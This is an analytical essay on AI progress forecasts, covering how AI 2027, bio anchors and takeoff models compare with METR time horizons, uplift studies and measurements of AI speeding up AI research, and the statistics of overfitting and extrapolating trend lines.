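Lifland and Jurkovic's two curves both start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. On the accelerating curve, the doubling time shrinks by 10% with each doubling. They chose 4.5 months by weighing METR's seven-month and 3.5-month estimates against a 2.5-month trend on SWE-bench Verified.

The forecast gave its doubling time as of March 2025, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 13 months later, in April 2026. Without the model's separate speed-up from AI doing research, the exponential curve reaches 1.9 hours by then and the accelerating curve reaches 2.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, which implies an average doubling time of 3.6 months over those 13 months.

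The two predictions depend somewhat on the dates used. Starting the comparison from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in late February 2025 raises them to about 2.0 and 2.6 hours. Ending it on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally, lowers them to 1.6 and 1.9 hours. The measured horizon is above both curves in every case.

But the choice of AI matters more. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, when the forecast curves were at about 82 and 95 minutes. Progress would have looked slower than *AI 2027* assumed in a comparison with Opus 4.6, but faster in a comparison with Mythos Preview two months later.

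### How the AI Futures Project graded its scenario

*AI 2027* made many other predictions, and most of them were too early. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At a pace of 50%, events would take twice as long as the scenario predicted.

In the scenario, for example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The scenario also has a leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, but its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's schedule.

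The 65% is consistent with the results for Mythos Preview, because time horizons were only one of several categories and already had one of the best scores. In that first grading, 80% horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Against the misdrawn graph on the website, their pace was only 0.66, so a reader who saw only the graph could reasonably have thought that horizons were well behind.

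Research uplift had the lowest score, at 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers said this was mostly because the group had revised its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. The group wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The AI Futures Project later estimated that uplift in late 2025 was about where it had originally thought uplift was in early 2025. Measured from the scenario's starting point, there was almost no progress, even if AI's real contribution grew substantially during the year.

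Revenue and valuation together scored about 80%, horizons 104%, and uplift 17%. These three scores average 67%, close to the overall grade of 65%, although the full grading also covers computing power and SWE-bench Verified. The 65% partly reflects a correction to an old estimate of uplift, so it doesn't measure how fast AI's abilities are improving.

The grade also depends on how the predictions are weighted. The group averaged over categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. That is a sensible reason, but someone who considers computing power a major driver of progress could defend weighting each prediction equally.

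In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as a summary figure. The increase from the earlier grade isn't clear evidence that AI caught up, because the list of predictions had changed. The group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, on which AI had done badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had been mostly right. It also began to grade public and internal uplift separately.

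Some of the scenario's other details were wrong. It had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead at no more than two months. It also had China merging its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The group considers the forecast of public concern about AI to be the largest error. One survey showed that concern barely rising.

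### From a pace to a date

The AI Futures Project also uses these grades to forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the pace and in early 2028 at 60%. In August, Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

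That caution seems right. The method assumes that AI will keep progressing at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, but the scenario itself accelerates. A typical simulation that matches the scenario's speed reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. At 75% of that pace from March 2025 onward, AI would reach it in about July 2027. To get there from 3.1 hours in April 2026, horizons would have to double every 2.8 months, compared with every 3.6 months over the previous year. Assuming a constant 75% therefore means assuming much of the acceleration that sceptics dispute, and the scenario's first year contains too little of that acceleration to test whether it will happen.

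### Biological anchors and Davidson's model

Older forecasts have had more time to be proved wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes how Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI in 2020. She used the human brain to estimate how much compute training would require, allowed for better algorithms, and worked out when a company could afford the training run. Her median date was 2050.

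That date has not arrived, but the inputs can be checked. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, checked them in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, he finds that Cotra and Davidson both came close on companies' spending and on how much computing power a dollar would buy, but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year when it was more like 200%. Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a sixfold improvement each year, would make the error even larger.

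A simplified example shows how much the assumed rate of algorithmic improvement matters. Suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020, and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows 3.4-fold a year and reaches that level in about 23 years, around 2043. If they improve by 200% a year, it grows 7.8-fold a year and reaches that level in between 13 and 14 years, around 2033.

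Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model to reflect faster growth in computing power and algorithms moves its median forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

This mistake seems to count against some of the model's inputs rather than its structure, since the update kept the equations and two of the main inputs were good forecasts. The model also made the mistake easy to find. By contrast, when METR's trend line turned out to be too low, forecasters couldn't tell from the line whether the cause was more computing power, better algorithms or a change in training.

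But the error in algorithmic progress came partly from the model's structure. Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of how quickly algorithms had become more efficient at matching AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. A model with a single rate for algorithmic progress has to assume that the rate on one task applies to others. Later research found instead that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold between tasks, and that it is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements.

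Cotra had said that she was least certain about this input. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist had also warned that her complicated model might depend on one or two rough guesses. He was right, but he expected the trouble to come mainly from hardware and mentioned algorithms only as a secondary example.

Another objection is that better information might not have changed the forecast. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure may have partly determined Cotra's answer in advance. If she had started with the right figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. The reader doesn't accuse her of deliberate deception, and nobody can test the suggestion now. Still, a corrected date is weaker evidence than an original one, because the person correcting it already knows which dates people now find plausible.

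The most distinctive parts of both models remain untested. No AI has yet shown whether comparisons with the brain give the right training requirement. The faster algorithmic progress isn't evidence for Davidson's feedback loop, because it began when AI was doing little of the research. On balance, the record is stronger evidence against the models' inputs than against their structure, but it also shows that a careful structure could not make the forecast date reliable while one important input was a guess.

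The AI Futures Project's more favorable view of brain-based forecasts comes mainly from older ones. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used comparisons with the brain to predict AGI in the late 2020s, which looks much more plausible now than it did then. In 1988, Hans Moravec wrongly predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. It is too early to judge the 2040 prediction or the late-2020s ones.

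### How well people predicted 2025

The survey that Epoch AI analysed shows how well people forecast without committing to a particular model. The AI Digest ran the survey, and most respondents found it through the AI Digest's social media account or newsletter. Half of the respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far more bullish than most of the public.

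The respondents' median forecasts were almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had not extrapolated the existing scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny.

Pimpale and colleagues' trend extrapolation, made at about the same time, did about as well as the survey on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench but much worse on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, which is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some of the more optimistic survey respondents had argued that companies would optimise heavily for this kind of task and that reasoning models would do well on it. The extrapolation had almost no data on reasoning models.

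The respondents did worst on revenue, which was nearly twice their median forecast. This was partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion for combined annualised revenue, which had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

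They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI points to an earlier study in which both biology experts and forecasters with strong track records drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with such work. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert on its panel had also expected too little progress on benchmarks. The respondents did overestimate public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

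Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was significantly more accurate. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks high scores are weaker evidence of progress toward AGI. Even perfectly accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

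### How much a year of results can show

The same problem arises with time horizons. METR's usual margin of error is about a factor of two, so Mythos Preview's 80% horizon could be from about 1.6 to 6.2 hours. Both of Lifland and Jurkovic's curves fall within that range.

A forecaster can work out roughly how much the measurement should change their mind. Suppose that METR's factor of two is a 95% interval and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A result of 3.1 hours is then about 2.1 times as likely if the accelerating curve is right as if the exponential one is. A forecaster who started out thinking the two equally likely should now give the accelerating curve a 68% probability. Opus 4.6's 70 minutes is about 1.3 times as likely if the exponential curve is right, which lowers this to 62%. The real evidence is weaker still, because new AIs also differ from any smooth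 trend by chance.

A year is long enough to reject a forecast that is far off. METR's long-run doubling time for the 80% horizon was 7.5 months, which would have given only 50 minutes by April 2026. On the same assumptions about error, the observed 3.1 hours is several hundred times as likely on the 4.5-month exponential as on the 7.5-month one. If the error is a factor of four, it is still about four times as likely, but the result barely helps to choose between the two faster curves.

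The two curves move further apart over time, but unless someone builds and times much longer tasks, they will become easy to tell apart only at task lengths that METR cannot reliably measure. By April 2027, the exponential curve reaches an 80% horizon of about 12 hours and the accelerating curve reaches about 52 hours. The 50% horizons would probably be well past 16 hours by then, and METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours. In February 2026, METR described even its enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. The AI Futures Project itself expected that, even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

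## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Takeoff models predict that AI will improve faster as it does more of the research. But a company's progress may also speed up because it buys more chips or finds a better way to train its models, so faster improvement doesn't show that takeoff models are right. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

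These explanations lead to different forecasts. Extra spending raises the pace only while companies can keep paying, a new training method gives a boost that may fade, and feedback can get stronger as AI improves. The lack of a visible speed-up isn't conclusive either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. In the same model, rapid progress can also occur without self-amplification.

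To tell the explanations apart, forecasters must measure what goes into research and how much AI adds to it. The explanations can also overlap. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that higher spending can be part of a feedback loop, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. They expect this loop to be slower than the one in which AI improves its own software.

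### The speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best scores on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly 90% faster. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores and used the data to estimate when the slope changed.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as one without, so a good fit doesn't prove that the pace changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore used hold-out tests to compare several curves. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The pace has been roughly steady since, at 14 or 15 points a year in data up to September 2026.

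AI's contribution to AI research is unlikely to have caused this speed-up. The best AIs of early 2024 could reliably do only very short programming tasks, and a year later METR still found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Feedback from AI to AI research should also have kept raising the pace after 2024, but the index sped up once and then grew steadily.

Higher spending is harder to rule out as an explanation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That growth by itself would explain steady progress but not a sudden change. However, they warn that estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain because companies publish so little.

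Kokotajlo's explanation, a temporary boost from scaled-up reinforcement learning, fits the timing better. How long such a boost lasts depends on how quickly companies scale up. As an invented example, suppose reinforcement learning used 1% of training compute in mid-2024 and grew 30-fold a year, while total training compute grew 4.5-fold a year. After about two years, reinforcement learning would make up half of the total, and after that it could grow only slightly faster than the total. The index had not clearly slowed by September 2026, but the slowdown would come later if companies scaled up more gradually. Companies could help show which explanation is right by publishing how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

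### Trials and surveys of uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomized trial. In METR's first such trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

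METR (2026) then ran a follow-up with AI tools from late 2025. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

The true speed-up may be much larger, because developers kept some tasks out of the trial when they expected AI to help with them. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The real saving is 25%, but the trial will find no saving if the developer submits only tasks from the second half. METR also found that many developers now run several AI agents at once. A developer may then complete three tasks in the time one used to take, even though each task still takes just as long from start to finish.

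Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's ability to judge their own productivity. In METR's survey of technical workers (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4- to 2-fold. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value. For example, a researcher who can make charts ten times as fast may make extra charts that add little value.

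The next table converts the trial results into speeds, so that 1 means AI makes no difference, and sets them beside people's own estimates.

| Source | Period | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial | early 2025 | 0.84 |
| METR follow-up, original developers | late 2025 | 1.22 |
| METR follow-up, new recruits | late 2025 | 1.04 |
| METR survey, value of work | March 2026 | 2 |
| Anthropic staff, using Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4 |
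| Anthropic staff, using its best internal model | October 2026 | 12 |

The estimates rise over time, but they come from different methods, people and AIs. METR's respondents put the value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. Because they all answered the same question, their answers are better evidence of a rising trend than a comparison between the trials and Anthropic's polls, although they estimated the 2025 figure from memory.

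METR has repeatedly warned against relying on Anthropic's internal surveys. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026), it criticised one survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

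Companies also publish figures on how much their staff use AI. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI's median researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day in late August, according to a chart reproduced by Simon Willison (2026). These figures show that the companies find AI useful enough to pay for, but they don't measure how much research the companies get in return.

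Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This comparison comes closer than counts of code to measuring what takeoff models call research taste, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes.

Time horizons don't show how much AI speeds up research either. Thomas Kwa of METR explains that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To convert a horizon into a speed-up, researchers would have to record how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves.

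### Measurements inside Anthropic

METR obtained better evidence in an 11-week investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

The speed-up is clearest in models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. The absence of unreleased models may be one reason Epoch AI's public index shows no similar acceleration. The index also follows the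 best model from any company, so one company can speed up without much changing the index's trend.

In May 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether Anthropic had started an acceleration, partly because Mythos might have used an unusually large amount of training compute. METR could check this explanation because it had access to Anthropic's records, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

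A rough calculation shows why such growth would have been hard to miss. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index, so gaining 15 points a year requires effective compute to grow tenfold a year, and gaining 30 points requires 100-fold growth. To reach the 30-point pace with software improving no faster than before, training compute would have to grow about 45-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold.

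METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is less certain, because ruling out training compute leaves other possible causes, such as better training methods that people devised. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much more useful AI has become in general. If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, part of the speed-up is a return to normal.

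Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the company's redactions make the attribution to AI hard for outsiders to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the missing details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but finds it hard to say exactly how much.

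### How a quarter of the work can add so little

In August 2026, Anthropic said that its AI systems were doing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.5 or more, but did not claim a sustained doubling.

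Because of bottlenecks, AI can lead this much of the work without doubling the pace of research. If AI did 26% of the work with no human labour, and the staff moved to the remaining 74%, Amdahl's law would give a labour uplift of 1.35. Research output would then rise by only 8% in Kwa's model, with chips fixed and labour raised to the power of 0.25.

Most of AI's contribution must therefore come from helping people with the other 74%. If AI makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the total labour uplift is 5.4 and research output rises 1.5-fold. Software research accounts for only about half of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress speeds up by about a quarter.

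That is too little to explain METR's findings. For AI alone to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software research would have to go about 2.4 times as fast. A twelvefold labour uplift could achieve this if labour's exponent were 0.35, the top of Kwa's range. Extra labour may be more useful than Kwa assumed, AI may help in ways that a labour uplift doesn't capture, such as choosing better experiments, or METR may have credited AI with too much of the acceleration.

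The work that AI leads may also be the least valuable. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot reaches only the lower branches, it can collect a lot of fruit that people would soon have picked anyway, leaving them the harder picking. The share of work done by AI would then rise much faster than the pace of discovery.

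A similar problem could make an acceleration temporary. Suppose a training run's cost is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process free, the run still costs half as much as before, so efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

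### Returns to research

To predict whether the speed-up will continue, a forecaster needs to know how much additional research improves software. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, for example, the return is 1. The measure corresponds to Davidson and Houlden's r.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. Based on these, they assume that research effort tripled each year. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building an AI.

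In older fields, from agriculture to semiconductors, keeping up a steady pace of progress has required more and more researchers. A post by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, summarised by Noahpinion in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, finds that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find too, and that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out.

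Forecasters also need to know whether AI can keep adding to research without extra chips. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer this from how AI companies divided their spending between labour and computing power as the relative prices changed. When one of the two gets cheaper, companies will spend a larger share of their budget on it if it can readily replace the other, and a smaller share if they need both.

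They measured computing power in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted all research computing power equally, labour and computing power were good substitutes, which would allow an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, labour and computing power were complements, and a shortage of chips would stop the explosion.

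The two versions can give different answers because they imply different prices. A given amount of computing power gets cheaper, but the largest models have grown so quickly that an experiment at their scale gets more expensive. If companies shift their spending towards chips, that input is getting cheaper by the first measure and more expensive by the second, so the same spending data supports opposite conclusions. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

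An experiment could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly give its research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents in place of some people to save money. A cheaper but weaker option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

Doubling the number of researchers would be too small a change to distinguish between the competing formulas, which give similar results until labour greatly outweighs computing power. Cutting a team's computing power would be more informative. If labour initially accounts for 30% of research input, a team with a hundredth of its usual computing power would produce 4% of its normal output under Cobb-Douglas, but only 1.9% under a CES function with ρ = −0.5. The company would then have to test the team's discoveries on its largest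 models. If they still worked there, small experiments could replace large ones, as the more explosive version of Whitfill and Wu's model assumes.

There is some evidence that many discoveries would not carry over in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large models. If improvements help only at ever larger scales, software progress will eventually stall if the number of chips is fixed. But researchers may have developed such algorithms because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed number, they would have had more reason to look for improvements that work at the current scale.

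### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these estimates into a test for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress

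Research effort and algorithmic progress are both measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimated return to research effort is 1, so 1% more effort improves algorithms by 1%. Each unit of log algorithmic progress adds an estimated 6.5 points to the index, so a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, which means a full point must raise it by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass this test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

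They estimate that the real figure has been about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop does not yet sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this estimate is generous. The staff probably overstated the uplift, which applies only to human work. If labour makes up a third of research costs, a fourfold labour uplift raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The loop would then have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself.

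However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If uplift had reached only 1.3 halfway through, research effort would have risen by 3% per point in the first half and 14% in the second, almost enough to pass the test. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues believe the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain too. The table shows how it changes with the estimate of algorithmic progress, assuming that research effort triples every year.

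| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the 9% estimate is already above the threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill describe their numbers as very loose and as a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

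METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled is consistent with the calculation. Anthropic kept adding chips while its progress sped up, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen without new chips or people. A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably, but the gains shrink with each pass unless the company adds more chips or people.

### Naam's case against an explosion

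Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The adjustment for labour's share of research costs gives a result at the lower end of his range. He stresses that better data could change his estimate and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam's argument relies partly on diminishing returns, which even fully automated research would face, and partly on the observation in September that progress had not yet accelerated. METR's report weakened the second point two months later. The report's figures come from one company and from an index that outsiders can't inspect, so they don't show that the whole field has sped up. However, Naam could not have seen the unreleased models that changed the trend.

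In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam questions whether companies can make up for weak feedback by running huge numbers of AIs. He finds that more agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones, and that this gain may even stop growing. If so, takeoff models that treat a million copies of an AI as a million extra researchers greatly overestimate their contribution. He acknowledges that experimental data is scarce, particularly on whether large groups of agents can make conceptual breakthroughs.

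Dwarkesh Patel, whose reply Noahpinion quotes, thinks that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has recently excelled at, in that both have many unsolved problems that can be solved with persistence and a wide knowledge of existing methods. If he is right, large numbers of agents could be very productive even without much originality. But unlike checking a proof, testing an idea in AI research may require training a large model on scarce chips.

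The time each pass through the loop takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder than recent economic models suggest. For example, if a company needs at least a month to train each new model, even a very strong loop can complete at most 12 passes a year. Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so its passes may already be short, but METR's public findings don't show how much each model contributed to the next.

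## When a simpler model forecasts better

Nobody has yet measured the feedback loop well, so a forecaster might prefer a trend line, which leaves the loop out, to a takeoff model with many uncertain parameters. A line through METR's horizons has two fitted parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Kwa's version has 8. Statisticians have good reasons to distrust extra parameters, but those reasons are strongest when a forecaster fits the parameters to data and predicts values close to that data. Forecasters who use takeoff models usually do neither.

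### How extra parameters fit noise

Measurements scatter around any trend, and a flexible curve fits both the trend and the scatter. Statisticians call this overfitting. In *When a good fit can be bad*, Pitt and Myung warn psychologists that a model of the mind can fit an experiment well for reasons unrelated to how the mind works. They argue that researchers should judge models by how well they generalise to new data.

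To calculate the damage in a simple case, suppose that the true trend is a straight line and a forecaster has 15 measurements with random errors. If the forecaster fits a polynomial with k coefficients, its squared errors on those measurements add up to 15 − k on average, in units of the noise's variance, because each coefficient absorbs one unit of noise. If someone repeats the measurements at the same 15 dates, the squared errors add up to 15 + k on average, because the curve still reflects the old noise and the new measurements have noise of their own.

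| Curve | Fitted numbers | Error on the original data | Error on repeated measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 13 | 17 |
| Parabola | 3 | 12 | 18 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Fourteenth-degree polynomial | 15 | 0 | 30 |

The curve that passes through every point makes the worst predictions.

### The Akaike and Bayesian criteria

The gap between the last two columns is always 2k. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that much the same correction applies to a wide class of models. For a curve fitted to n points with random errors of unknown size, his criterion (AIC) is, apart from a constant:

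AIC = n × ln(total squared error) + 2k

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k × ln(n). For both, the model with the lowest value wins.

With 15 points, one more parameter improves the AIC if it cuts the squared error by more than about 12.5%, because 15 × ln(old error ÷ new error) must be greater than 2. For the BIC, the threshold is ln(15), or 2.71, which requires a cut of about 16.5%. A common small-sample correction to the AIC raises its requirement to about 22.5% for going from a line to a parabola. With 100 points, a cut of about 2% is enough for the AIC and 4.5% for the BIC, since a small improvement over many points is less likely to be luck.

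*Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) explains that the AIC is meant to select the model that will predict best, while the BIC is meant to select the most probable one. However much data a forecaster collects, the AIC will sometimes select a model that is more complicated than the truth, which may be acceptable to someone who only wants good predictions.

In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, Forster and Sober (1994) use Akaike's result to argue that data can support one form of curve over another, because the data allow an estimate of how accurately each will predict. On the traditional view, data can't show what form a curve should take, so scientists have to choose using prior probabilities, background theory or a preference for simplicity. A forecaster who accepts Forster and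 Sober's argument can choose a simpler curve on the grounds that one with fewer fitted numbers picks up less noise, without believing that AI progress is simple.

They apply the same reasoning to ad hoc theories, which have special exceptions added to save them. A kink in METR's trend in 2024 is such an exception. It adds two fitted numbers, the date of the kink and the new slope, so a forecaster can accept it only if it improves the fit enough. With 15 data points, it has to cut the squared error by 23% under the AIC or 30% under the BIC.

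### Predicting far outside the data

Akaike's correction, in the form that forecasters usually apply to a fitted curve, estimates the error on new measurements at the old dates. A forecast for 2030 is for a new date. van Ommen points out that the AIC tacitly assumes that new inputs match the old ones, and proposes replacing the penalty 2k with k + κ, where κ (kappa) depends on how far the new input lies from the old ones. For a straight line through n points with a known amount of noise:

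κ = 1 + n × (distance from the average date)² ÷ (sum of the squared distances of all n points)

Over the original dates, κ averages exactly k, so the penalty is Akaike's 2k. Beyond those dates, κ grows quickly, and much more quickly for flexible curves. The table applies van Ommen's formula to 15 AIs released six months apart over seven years, whose horizons typically differ from the trend by one doubling. It shows the fitted curve's errors, assuming the true trend is a straight line.

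| Date predicted | κ, line | Typical error, line | κ, parabola | Typical error, parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the data | 2 | 0.37 doublings | 3 | 0.45 doublings |
| 1 year after the last AI | 5.3 | 0.60 | 19 | 1.1 |
| 2 years after | 7.5 | 0.71 | 46 | 1.7 |
| 4 years after | 13 | 0.93 | 168 | 3.3 |

The line and the parabola fit the data almost equally well. Four years past the end of the data, the line is typically off by a factor of about 1.9 and the parabola by a factor of 10. The AIC adds a penalty of 2 for the parabola's extra parameter in every row, while van Ommen's version adds 156 in the last row.

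This argument for straight lines holds only if the trend is straight. If the trend bends, the line's error also grows with distance. In this example, the parabola predicts better on average if the bend is large enough to put the best-fitting line more than 3.2 doublings off after four years. A bend of that size puts the line off by only half a doubling at the last AI, which is half the usual scatter. Fifteen AIs are too few to reliably reveal such a slight bend, so the data can't show which curve will forecast better. The same problem arises with Moss's four curves, which fit METR's actual results about equally well.

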